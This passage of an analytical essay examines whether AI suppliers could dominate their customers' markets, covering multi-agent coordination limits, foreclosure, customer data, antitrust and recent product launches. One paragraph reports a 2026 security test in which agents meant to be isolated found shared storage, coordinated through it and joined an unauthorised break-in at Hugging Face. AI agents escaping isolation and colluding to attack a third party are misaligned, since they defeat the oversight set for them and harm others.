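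An AI that scored 4 on both would be more than twice as competent as any one of these people. It would still lose to the mixed team if the two coordinated equally well and cost the same per worker. Adding more copies wouldn't raise its competence, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses.

Specialists also earn more when they work with other kinds of specialists. Coders earn 1.49 each when they can work only with other coders, and 4.13 when writers join them. Two people who score only 1 for both tasks would rank last on a test of individual ability, but with a coordination of 0.97 they earn 2.41 each as coordinators, compared with 0.70 working alone.

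The human team's advantage comes from its variety, which a team of AIs could also have. The example has only one type of AI, but AI companies sell several models and could train others to specialise. If one model scored 9 for coding and another 9 for writing, a team of both could match the human team. I therefore expect this protection for human firms to be temporary.

### Four kinds of AI, and two ways to lose a job

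Imas and colleagues then add AI to an economy of 14 people, made up of the 12 specialists and two coordinators. One market will buy any amount at a fixed price. The other is a niche market with demand for at most 200 units.

| AI | Ability at tasks | Coordination | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best people | Below 1 | AI firms have about seven copies; everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
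| Supercompetent | Better than everyone | At or below 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies; specialists move to the niche market and coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best people | Above 1 | One giant AI firm serves the large market; specialists keep jobs in the niche market, but some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligent | Better than everyone | Above 1 and better than everyone | One giant AI firm serves the large market; specialists still work in the niche market, and coordinators are unemployed |

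In this example, better coordination produces the giant firm even if the AI is fairly ordinary at coding and writing, while making AI better at tasks never does. The last row describes AI that has only just passed the threshold, and Imas and colleagues don't say what would happen to the specialists if the AI kept improving.

Past the threshold, the number of AI workers in the giant firm may fall again, even if the firm dominates its market. Each copy produces more as coordination improves, so the firm needs fewer copies to supply everything its customers want.

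People can lose their jobs gradually or all at once. A firm that employs both people and AI can replace people a few at a time. In one example, as AI's scores for coding and writing rise from 3 to 3.4, the number of specialists in such a firm falls steadily, reaching zero at about 3.3.

In the sudden case, people and AI work in separate firms. People won't work for less than 1, which is also the cost of running one copy of the AI. Teams of six people produce 13.8 per person. The AI scores 4 on both tasks, and its coordination improves from 0.80. At 0.85, firms with about 11 copies produce 13.7 per copy, so the human teams are still slightly cheaper. With a little more improvement, the AI firms become cheaper and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

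Employment figures would not have shown that the human firms were about to close, because everyone had a job until the AI firms became cheaper. Real human firms differ in cost and quality, so they would probably close over a longer period. The example also shows that AI firms can replace human firms without any AI firm becoming large, since eleven copies were enough.

Wages in the model change for two reasons. A technology effect changes what a worker is worth to a firm that stays as it is, and a reorganisation effect comes from firms closing or changing their size or staff. The two can work in opposite directions. Raising average coordination by 0.01 increases output by about 2% in a firm of six but about 7% in a firm of 1,000, so human coordinators may earn more as AI makes firms larger, even while AI gets better at their job. In one simulation, their pay rises and then falls, though it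 would have fallen throughout if firms had not changed.

### Who would own the giant firm

In the model, anyone can rent any number of copies of the AI at the same price, so the giant firm could just as well be a bank or a supermarket chain as an AI company. Imas and colleagues also assume that competition, including the threat of a newcomer replacing the whole industry, leaves every firm just breaking even, so the giant firm wouldn't make its owners unusually rich. Most of the benefit of its low costs would go to its customers.

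An AI company would profit only if premise 4 held and no rival offered comparable AI. The giant firm also dominates only one market, whereas premise 5 is about a company that runs many industries. The model gives good reason to expect fewer and larger companies within an industry if AI becomes supercooperative, but much less reason to expect the same company in every industry.

Other assumptions make the model simpler than a real economy. It measures coordination with a single number, and Imas and colleagues call the formula in their example "a little 'ad hoc'", though some of their results hold for a wider range of formulas. They present the results as consequences of the assumptions rather than as a forecast. In practice, they expect regulation, competition among AI suppliers, shortages of capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over.

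### How well AI agents work together now

Researchers can measure how close AI is to the threshold, and so far it appears to be well below it. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling a team then raises its output by 39% to 60%, and 100 agents produce only 9 to 23 times as much as one. In a large firm, this power corresponds to y in the formula. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the main reason for using many agents.

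They also cite two 2025 studies. Cemri and colleagues found that teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because of misunderstandings, lost information and poor checking. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Both studies used models that are now old, so the size of these failures is a poor guide to how the best agents of late 2026 would perform.

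Research from 2026 still finds that larger teams run into trouble.

- **Teams get in their own way.** *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance rises to a peak and then falls as copies are added, while the amount of text they process grows with the square of their number.
- **Doubling a team can more than halve its efficiency.** In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 cut efficiency per agent from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3. Total output still usually rose for competent models.
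- **More agents usually help, but not always.** In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook a team of seven after about five tasks.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of AI agents with networks of computers, which have had similar problems for decades. Agents may overwrite each other's work or do the same job twice. Even when each agent has its own assignment, the gains from adding agents follow roughly the same laws as in computing. The best known is Amdahl's law, under which a job can never go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it has to happen in sequence. Building a hospital involves many steps that have to happen in sequence. For example, the floor has to dry before anyone can install the scanners, however many agents are working on the project.

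Copies are also poor at checking one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent opinions a team really provides:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is how closely their answers agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to about two independent ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of the same agent that debated their answers gave no more variety than a single copy. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 debating copies were equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when the copies didn't see each other's answers.

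On the arithmetic problems, the 30 copies tended to agree even when they were wrong. Mixing different models helped, but changing how the copies communicated did not. Most of the models were small open-weight ones, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems. If the pattern holds for those too, a client business would have an advantage over an AI supplier that used only its own model, because the client could buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and have each model check the others.

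Agents do better when their tasks are independent. Anthropic found that a group of agents that coordinated their search for security flaws built its own tools and learned to specialise. Anthropic expects such groups to outperform agents working separately. One agent missing a flaw didn't spoil another's work. Anthropic says coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another, as in large software projects. Running a company is more like a large software project, because a purchasing agent's mistake can leave the sales agent with nothing to sell.

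Training may make AI agents better at coordinating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says developers often assign each agent a fixed role in advance, but predicts they will train agents to coordinate instead. This has been difficult so far. According to Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that agents in training tend to settle into working separately. He credited coordination with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

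An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can coordinate on a large scale without being trained to. During a security test, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered a shared storage area and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not do their assigned task. I think it is a more serious problem for Dai's argument, which assumes that the copies are loyal. These agents worked together well enough to break into another company, which nobody had asked them to do.

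As of December 2026, nobody had shown that AI could manage one large company, let alone companies in many industries, so premise 5 was unproven. Even AI-run shops had needed human help. But this evidence doesn't show that AI's ability to coordinate has a permanent limit below 1, and it could improve as quickly as AI's other abilities have.

### Why firms might get smaller instead

AI may also make markets cheaper to use, since an AI agent can look for suppliers, compare their prices and check their work. If that becomes cheap enough, Coase's theory implies that a company has less reason to do things itself.

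In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict that many industries will split into small specialised businesses for this reason. A customer would describe a job to an AI agent, which would divide it among competing suppliers through a shared technical standard. Twenty suppliers that all work together might need 190 separate connections without a standard, but only 20 with one, because each supplier connects just once.

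The prediction depends on how hard the finished work is to check. If a job involves ten suppliers and the result is wrong, somebody has to find out which one caused the problem. Klein and Wieczorek think small firms will win only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the number of suppliers on a job. They also expect the change mainly where knowledge moves quickly and customers can easily transfer their records. Industries with expensive equipment or heavy regulation may become more concentrated. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this kind of arrangement, so they have an interest in the prediction.

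The other argument for smaller firms is that specialists can keep up with new knowledge more cheaply because they spread the cost over many clients. This is true of human specialists, who take years to train, but it is less convincing for AI, since a company could teach one copy a new medical guideline and then update every other copy in its hospitals. A large company can spread the cost over its own divisions, as a specialist does over clients.

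There are some signs of smaller firms. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI have about 25% fewer employees and fewer levels of management than similar startups. Their model predicts this at the present stage, when AI is good at tasks but poor at coordination. But a firm with 20 people and thousands of AI agents may still have as many customers as a firm with far more employees.

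AI lowers the cost of management and the cost of using markets, so its effect on firm size depends on which falls more. Suppose a company spends $20,000 a year managing its own payroll department and would spend $30,000 finding and supervising an outside supplier. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, the difference shrinks from $10,000 to $1,000. The company might then choose the supplier because it does slightly better work or accepts liability for mistakes. When both costs are very small, they matter little in deciding how large a firm should be.

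The accountability assets described earlier could keep some firms from splitting up even if dividing their work becomes easy. An accounting firm might let any agent use its invoice reader but keep the audit evidence and final signature to itself. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar add that customers who let an agent handle everything may end up with important rules, such as when to refuse an insurance claim, buried in its instructions, with nobody responsible for testing or updating them. Hydari and Muzaffar call the cost of sorting this out later "rule debt".

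Even if markets were full of small firms, an AI company could have a great deal of power in many industries without running any hospitals or banks itself. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar point out that customers would reach those firms through a general AI agent, and the company that owned the agent would decide which firms it used. That company could send work to its own product or, where contracts allowed, learn from the firms' answers how to replace them. A shared technical standard would let every firm connect to the agent, but it wouldn't oblige the agent to choose any of them.

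## How an AI supplier can hold back customers it competes with

If an AI company opened a law practice while still selling AI to other law firms, those firms would depend on a competitor. The company could stop serving them, serve them badly, keep its best model from them, or learn their methods from the work they send it. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies its rivals in another market an input they need, or makes that input worse. Premise 6 is that neither the law nor the client businesses could stop an AI company from taking over the clients' markets, whether by foreclosure or by ordinary competition.

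### When it pays to treat a customer badly

Two coding apps run on an AI company's model, and the company owns one of them. The independent app has 100,000 users, and the AI company earns $5 a month in fees on each of them after costs. It earns $20 a month on each user of its own app.

If the AI company slows down the independent app, 10,000 users move to the AI company's own app. The company gains $20 a month from each of them and loses a $5 fee, so it earns $150,000 more a month. But the independent app may then take its other 90,000 users to another AI supplier, which would cost the AI company $450,000 a month. Slowing the app down is worthwhile only if the chance of losing those users is below one in three.

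| Change to the example | Slowing the rival pays if the chance that it leaves is below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The AI company earns $40 on each user of its own app | 78% |
| The AI company earns $10 in fees on each of the rival's users | 11% |
| Only 2,000 users move to the AI company's app | 6% |

The same trade-off is central to *The Inference Bottleneck*, the model mentioned earlier of an AI supplier that competes with its own customers. Its author, Gaston Besanson of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, lets the supplier decide how good a service each app gets. People then choose among the apps by quality and price. The supplier gives its rivals worse service than its own app when:

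a × m × s × [(1 − s) + r] > p × h × e / q

Discrimination is profitable when the left side is larger than the right. The left side is the value of the business that the company's own app wins as the gap in service widens. It depends on how much of an app's quality comes from the AI (a), the company's profit margin on its own app (m), and the market shares of that app (s) and of each rival (r). The right side is the fees the company loses as rivals leave. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival uses the company's AI at all (h), how readily rivals leave when service gets worse (e) and the quality they now receive (q).

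In the model, poor service also hurts an app indirectly. An app with slow AI attracts fewer users, so its developer has less reason to improve the rest of it.

A supplier is more tempted to hold back customers once they have built their products around its model. Besanson and Celani's companion essay, also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, describes a pattern, "open early / closed late", in which a supplier is generous until customers depend on it and then tightens its terms. If switching suppliers would cost an app company $1 million, its current supplier can make the service worth almost $1 million less to the company before it leaves.

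The main limit of Besanson's model is that it has only one AI supplier, so an app that switches to Google and an app that goes out of business both count as lost fees. With several good suppliers, customers would leave more readily, and the condition would be harder to meet. Besanson leaves competition between suppliers to later work.

Besanson also uses the model to rank real companies by how much worse they would treat their rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google scores highest, at 0.27. But with the paper's values for Google, the formula can't produce a score above 0.09, whatever Google's market share. The model is therefore more useful for understanding what makes discrimination tempting than for ranking companies.

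### Cutting off access

A supplier that cuts off a customer is certain to lose that customer's fees, so it needs a stronger motive than a supplier that only slows the customer down. It might want the customer's users, or it might fear that the customer is helping a rival.

The large AI companies' contracts give them some room to restrict customers they compete with. According to terms Brookings quoted in March 2026, Anthropic's customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Under Google's terms, developers "may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI forbids using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's clause is broader than the other two because it covers rival products as well as rival models. Since Anthropic now sells legal and financial tools, a literal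 reading would let it cut off many of the software firms that serve lawyers and banks.

Four cut-offs are on record.

| Date | Supplier | Customer | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, a coding app | OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic said OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI | xAI was using Claude, through the coding app Cursor, while developing its own model |
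| August 2026 (notice given) | OpenAI | Cursor | SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had bought it |

In every case the customer was a rival AI company or a firm that a rival was buying. None was a law firm, bank or hospital whose market the supplier wanted to enter. Windsurf is the closest to what client businesses fear, because it was still an independent app and Anthropic had recently launched Claude Code for the same programmers. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a plausible reason, but Anthropic would have made the same decision if it wanted to win Windsurf's users.

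The Cursor case is the best documented. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12, giving about two and a half months' notice, which it said was the most its contract allowed. OpenAI said it did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, adds that OpenAI based its complaint partly on a breach by xAI, which OpenAI says Musk admitted under oath.

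Cursor had little to fear from OpenAI's withdrawal. Its co-founder said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, according to 鲍, in *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*. On the same day, Tom Brown of Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had Grok 4.5, a model it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

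Brown's offer is also evidence of how Anthropic applies its own terms. Cursor competes directly with Claude Code, so Anthropic could have called it a competing product. Instead, it chose to sell Cursor more AI the same week that OpenAI was withdrawing. As long as suppliers compete in this way, the main effect of cutting off a customer is that the customer's fees go to another supplier.

Few customers are as strong as Cursor, for which SpaceX paid $60 billion. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out that nine in ten startups in one 2025 group at Y Combinator, a startup investor, were building on AI from the ground up, and nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A startup whose product works with only one model could run out of money while rebuilding it for another. It can protect itself by testing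 a second model from the start and negotiating a long notice period, but the testing takes engineering time and a supplier may not agree to the notice period for a small customer.

Brookings raises a harder case, in which all three suppliers enforce their terms against the same firm. That firm would have to fall back on an open-weight model.

### Slower or poorer service

An AI company can hold back a rival by giving it bad service while the rival keeps paying. The company could answer the rival's requests more slowly, limit how many the rival can send, let the model consider less text at once, or give new features to its own app first. If customers found out, the company would lose their trust and probably some of their business.

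Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than independent coding apps built on Claude. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and suspected the company of moving computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A general shortage of chips or a change in what people asked the model to do could have had the same effect, so the complaints are very weak evidence that Anthropic favoured its own app.

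Better evidence would come from sending identical requests at the same time through the supplier's own app and through the access it sells to developers. Besanson proposes repeating this for months, in several regions and at several price tiers, and comparing delays, errors and usage limits. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the supplier's own app may store common answers or give the model extra instructions, which can make it faster or better without any unfair treatment.

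Customers can respond to worse service without knowing its cause. An app maker that already uses two suppliers can send both the same sample of jobs every week and move its work to whichever does better. A large customer can also ask for guaranteed speeds and a refund when the supplier misses them. Neither measure protects a firm that depends on a feature only one model has.

An AI company can also have its assistant send users to the company's own products, as the previous section described. Besanson's model predicts that this will happen more when users pay little attention and outsiders can't see how the assistant chooses what to recommend.

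Microsoft's record is mildly reassuring. It was an early investor in OpenAI, owns the most widely used office software, and could have kept its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. But in March 2026 it let business customers choose Claude for much of the same work. Besanson credits pressure from competing models and European regulators. Microsoft was choosing between suppliers, though, and a company choosing between its own product and a rival's would be more tempted to favor its own.

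### Keeping the best model for chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about a dozen partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos was much better at cybersecurity, by 25% to 40% on tests according to Besanson, who estimates that 95% of Anthropic's paying customers had no access to it. A security company outside the programme would have had trouble matching one inside it.

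Commercial advantage doesn't explain this case well. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Anthropic also published its safety reasons and promised a wider release once it had adequate safeguards. If a model can find ways into other people's computers, limiting who has it may benefit everyone except the customers left out.

A company could still use the same arrangement as cover to shut out competitors. Besanson proposes that companies publish their reasons for restricting access, admit every firm with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and state what has to happen before general release. By those criteria, a company that shared a drug-discovery model with only one friendly drug maker, without an explanation or release plan, would look very different from Anthropic in April.

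Besanson expects the advantage from a withheld AI model to last as long as its owner withholds it, because the analysis assumes a single supplier. With several suppliers, the advantage would end as soon as another one released an equally good model.

OpenAI targeted a competitor more directly when it refused to supply Cursor with its next model, Astra, while preparing to sell the model to others. IDC says Cursor had a contractual right to future OpenAI models but would lose that right along with the contract. A customer can therefore negotiate for prompt access to new models, but that promise protects it only as long as the supplier is obliged to continue the contract.

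### Learning from customers' data

In July 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, told CNBC that companies were "livid" with their AI suppliers. According to Semafor, he said the companies were paying for tokens that created no value and feared that the suppliers would get their intellectual property. Palantir sells software that helps companies use AI on their own data, so it stands to gain if those companies distrust their AI suppliers. But some satisfied customers have a similar worry. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis and likes Claude Fable 5, said it was "very uncomfortable" to send everything a firm knows to someone who may be trying to replace it.

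In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026), two law students at Stanford, argue that an AI company that learned from its customers' data would eventually know enough to compete with them. Businesses send the company their documents, questions and corrections. If it learned from these, its models would get better at the businesses' own work and pull further ahead of open-weight models. The businesses would then depend on the company more and have less power to refuse its terms, so it could demand more data.

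No public evidence shows that a leading AI company trains its models on business customers' data against their wishes, and the contracts forbid it. OpenAI promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Under its terms, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services".

Dinneen and Vagle think these promises leave gaps:

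- **Uses other than training.** A company might use customers' work to write tests for its models or improve the instructions it gives them. It is unclear whether the contracts forbid this.
- **Information derived from the data.** A summary of how thousands of accountants use a model may not count as any one customer's content. Anthropic has published methods for sorting customers' conversations into categories after removing identifying details, at least for safety monitoring.
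- **Changes to the terms.** AI companies can usually amend their terms without the customer's agreement, for instance when they release a new model.

In a recent example, Anthropic did not offer Fable 5 to organisations that pay for an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data. Anthropic said that it had to retain data for safety work and did not train on that data. That may well be true, but firms that wanted the best model still had to accept a weaker guarantee about their data.

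AI companies can also learn how other businesses work through the engineers they send to help large customers set up their systems. Semafor reports that these engineers return knowing how banks, retailers and manufacturers operate. A promise not to train models on a customer's files does not cover what an engineer remembers, although a separate confidentiality agreement might.

A supplier that broke its promises would risk losing the business customers who provide much of its income. But only the supplier knows what went into a model, so customers might never find out. If a breach were worth $20 million to the supplier and had a one in ten chance of being detected, a court award of $50 million would mean an expected penalty of $5 million, less than the $20 million gain.

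Customers can reduce the risk by running an open-weight model on their own machines for their most sensitive work. Dinneen and Vagle also advise them to list what the supplier may do with their data and forbid everything else, since a list of forbidden uses soon goes out of date. Trade-secret law can help if a firm shared a particular secret, such as a formula, under a duty of confidence. It protects the general know-how contained in millions of ordinary requests much less well. If a secret does end up inside a model, a court might order the supplier to pay a royalty but is unlikely to order it to delete the whole model.

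An AI supplier's access to customer data is a bigger worry for firms that sell mainly expertise, such as consultants, than for hospitals. A supplier with a hospital's records would still lack its building and permits.

### Why American law rarely makes a firm serve its rivals

In the United States, a customer that loses access has little hope of getting it back in court. Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, explains the two most important Supreme Court decisions. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the court held a dominant ski company liable for ending a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour, because it had given up short-term profit to drive the neighbour out. In *Trinko* (2004), a case about the telephone company Verizon, the court was sceptical of any general duty to deal with rivals and did not want judges setting prices. Jing concludes that a plaintiff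 must now show that the monopolist sacrificed profitable business only to harm a competitor. *Trinko* also narrowed the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something its rivals can't do without.

Windsurf would have had trouble meeting that standard. It would have had to prove that Anthropic was a monopolist, even though OpenAI and Google were selling comparable models, and then rule out Anthropic's explanation that it did not want to supply OpenAI.

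A claim about data would probably fail too. The Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, punishes a firm for excluding its rivals but not for exploiting its customers. Dinneen and Vagle describe the result as a catch-22: when an AI company demands a law firm's data in return for access, it isn't yet a competitor, and when it later opens a law practice, it adds competition, which antitrust law is meant to encourage. The law firm would have a plausible case only if the AI company came dangerously close to monopolising legal work, and by then the law firm might be out of business.

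The part of premise 6 about competition law is therefore close to true in the United States. The part about customers is false for now, because they can switch to other suppliers. If one company got far ahead of the rest, as premise 4 requires, its American customers would lose their main defence, and competition law would give them very little protection.

### Rules that would require equal treatment

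Ramzanali and Wheeler, who is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, want Congress or the states to give AI companies duties like those of railways and telephone companies. A supplier could not discriminate unfairly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with it, or use customers' data to copy their products. It could still build its own products.

Besanson's version, "Neutral Inference", would apply only to a supplier that many apps depend on and can't easily leave, that competes with them, and that has measurably treated them worse. Such a supplier would have to give similar customers similar service and fair terms, keep records of how its assistant chooses between products, and justify any limits on who gets its best model.

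Dinneen and Vagle concentrate on data. They would let companies share, without breaking antitrust law, what protections they have negotiated, since only the supplier now knows who got the best terms. They also propose outside audits of training data, a legal duty not to misuse it, and fixed damages for each breach. American telephone companies already have a similar duty. They need a customer's consent to use what they learn from carrying that customer's calls to market other services.

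None of this was federal law when these proposals appeared, and Brookings thought Congress unlikely to act.

The European Union has stronger laws, but they don't fit the problem well. Under its competition rules, it can punish a dominant firm for exploiting customers as well as for excluding rivals. When the European Commission investigated Amazon for using sellers' private data to compete with them, Amazon agreed to stop. The Digital Markets Act later banned the practice for the largest platforms, and it also forbids them from favouring their own products. But according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Commission decided in 2026 not to extend the act to generative AI. Ordinary competition cases take years. Europe also has rules to help customers switch between cloud providers, but Constantin notes that these don't protect a customer whose provider stops serving it.

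The United Kingdom can write rules for one company at a time. Under a 2024 act, its Competition and Markets Authority can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then require it to treat business users fairly. In 2025 the authority gave Google this status in search but did not include its Gemini assistant at that stage.

Equal-treatment rules have costs, and some of the best objections to them come from people who favour intervention. In Besanson's model, strict neutrality is not ideal if AI companies invest partly because they expect to profit from their own apps. The best rule tolerates some difference in service, though Besanson can't say how much. Any rule would need some tolerance anyway, because an audit can't measure small differences reliably.

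A rule that made client businesses compete harder would not always help their customers either. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, policies that increase price competition among these businesses benefit consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Otherwise the businesses spend too little on improving their products. Policies that increase competition on quality always benefit consumers, but they move profit from the client businesses to the AI supplier, and most advocates of these rules want the opposite.

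A ban on cutting off competitors would also need exceptions. OpenAI would not want to supply a company that it believed was breaking its contract, and a regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI honestly believed this. Suppliers could also cite safety as a reason to cut off a competitor, and sometimes the concern would be justified.

Dinneen and Vagle warn that strict rules against a harm nobody has yet observed could stifle useful competition, but that acting too late could leave a few companies in control of much of the economy. Besanson estimates that discrimination already costs between $35 billion and $95 billion a year, but the estimate is based on an assumed gap in service that nobody has measured. Regulators could begin by measuring that gap with matched tests of speed and quality. The tests would not stop any AI company from entering a market, and the results would give customers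 a reason to stay with a supplier or leave it without waiting for a court ruling.

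## Where AI companies have entered their customers' markets

AI companies have competed with some of their customers since early 2025, mostly by selling software. A few have since sold services or bought businesses, but none is known to run an ordinary business, such as a law practice or a hospital, for profit.

| How far the AI company went | Publicly known cases by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling a tool that competes with a customer's tool | Four main fields: coding, law, finance and design |
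| Selling a service | Two consultancies that install AI, and a third on the way |
| Owning all or part of an operating business | Three: Cursor (SpaceX), Coefficient Bio (Anthropic) and a stake in Thrive Holdings (OpenAI) |
| Running an ordinary business for profit | None |

The last row leaves out experiments, such as the shop in Anthropic's office.

### Claude Code and the sale of Cursor

Before Anthropic had a coding product, many programmers used its models to write code through Cursor, an app that ran largely on those models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched a competing app, Claude Code. OpenAI now sells one called Codex, and Google sells Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity.

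By March 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares, according to CB Insights figures that Brookings cites. Claude Code had gone from nothing to about a quarter of the market in 13 months. Other apps must have lost share, but they didn't necessarily lose customers. If a market grows from $1 billion to $4 billion, a firm whose share drops from 40% to 25% still increases its revenue from $400 million to $1 billion.

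Cursor kept many customers. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Cursor's revenue from August 14 to September 30 at $608 million, or about $4.6 billion a year at that pace.

By then it belonged to SpaceX, which completed the purchase on August 14. SpaceX paid in shares, and the deal valued Cursor's parent company at $60 billion. SpaceX recorded the price as $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future service. Cursor (2026) said it sold to get computing power, since SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Cursor also had good reason to rely less on Anthropic, a supplier that was competing with it, though its announcement doesn't mention Anthropic.

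On November 30 SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build, after its own Grok models. Some programmers had chosen Cursor because it didn't favour any one supplier. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who now works for SpaceX, promised to keep offering a choice of models, and the app still includes other companies' models. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models on November 12, but Ehsan says it reportedly extended access without setting an end date.

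Cursor's owners did very well after their main supplier entered their market, but Cursor is no longer independent. The owners were also lucky to find a buyer that had plenty of chips and wanted a popular coding app. A smaller startup in the same position might not have found a buyer.

### Legal and financial tools

In early February 2026, Anthropic released legal and financial plugins for Claude Cowork, its app for office tasks. The legal plugin can review contracts, sort nondisclosure agreements and draft standard replies, according to Marchese in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Anthropic said that the plugin does not give legal advice and that a licensed lawyer should check its work.

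On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell more than 17% in Toronto. RELX, which owns the competing LexisNexis, fell 14%. DIGIT lists other falls that day, including 13% each for the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer and the London Stock Exchange Group, 10% for the accounting-software firm Sage, nearly 8% for the education publisher Pearson and 7% for the credit-reporting company Experian.

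A plugin that reviews contracts can't take many customers from Pearson or Experian. Investors seem to have treated its launch as a sign of AI companies' broader intentions, and sold shares in any firm whose main product was information.

Investors had been selling RELX shares for some time before February 3. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026) reports that RELX had its worst day since 1988, which left its shares at half their value of a year earlier. If the shares stood at 100 a year earlier, they had already fallen to about 58 before the 14% drop on February 3 took them to 50.

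Some of the day's losses were also short-lived. On February 24 Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect to products such as DocuSign and Salesforce, and Thomson Reuters' chief executive spoke at the event. Thomson Reuters gained 11% and RELX 5.5%, according to the Law Gazette.

### Claude Design and Figma

Figma makes software for designing websites and apps. It had built Claude into its products, and Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, sat on its board. Krieger resigned on April 14, 2026, the same day The Information reported that Anthropic's next model would come with design tools, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026).

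Anthropic launched Claude Design three days later. According to DesignRush (2026), the tool turns written requests into prototypes, slide decks and marketing material, and Figma's shares fell 7% on the day of the launch.

Krieger, an executive at one of Figma's AI suppliers, stayed on Figma's board until three days before the supplier launched a competing product. Directors normally see a company's plans. That doesn't mean Krieger passed anything on, but a customer would be wise to ask an AI company's executives to leave its board much earlier.

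As with RELX, most of the fall in Figma's shares came before the launch of Anthropic's competing product, Claude Design. The shares were already down by nearly half for the year, and on the afternoon of the launch Reuters' *BUZZ-Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026) put the loss at 49.1%. By November 4 the loss had shrunk to about 41%, according to CNBC figures in EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices* (2026), which left the shares about 16% higher than on launch day.

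### Falling shares and growing sales

A share price reflects all the profit that investors expect a company to make in the future. Suppose a company will earn $100 million next year and investors want a return of 9% a year. If they expect its profit to grow by 4% a year forever, the company is worth $2 billion, which is $100 million divided by 5%, the gap between the two rates. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth $1.67 billion, or 17% less. Thomson Reuters' shares could therefore fall by 17% in a day even if no customers left.

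Sales are better evidence of whether customers left, and so far they have kept growing.

| Company | Share-price fall after the launch | Revenue growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | More than 17% in a day | 9% in its legal division, third quarter of 2026 |
| RELX | 14% in a day | 10% in its legal division, first nine months of 2026 |
| Figma | About 7% in a day | 43%, third quarter of 2026 |
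| Harvey | Not listed on a stock exchange | Roughly 100% from March to September 2026 |

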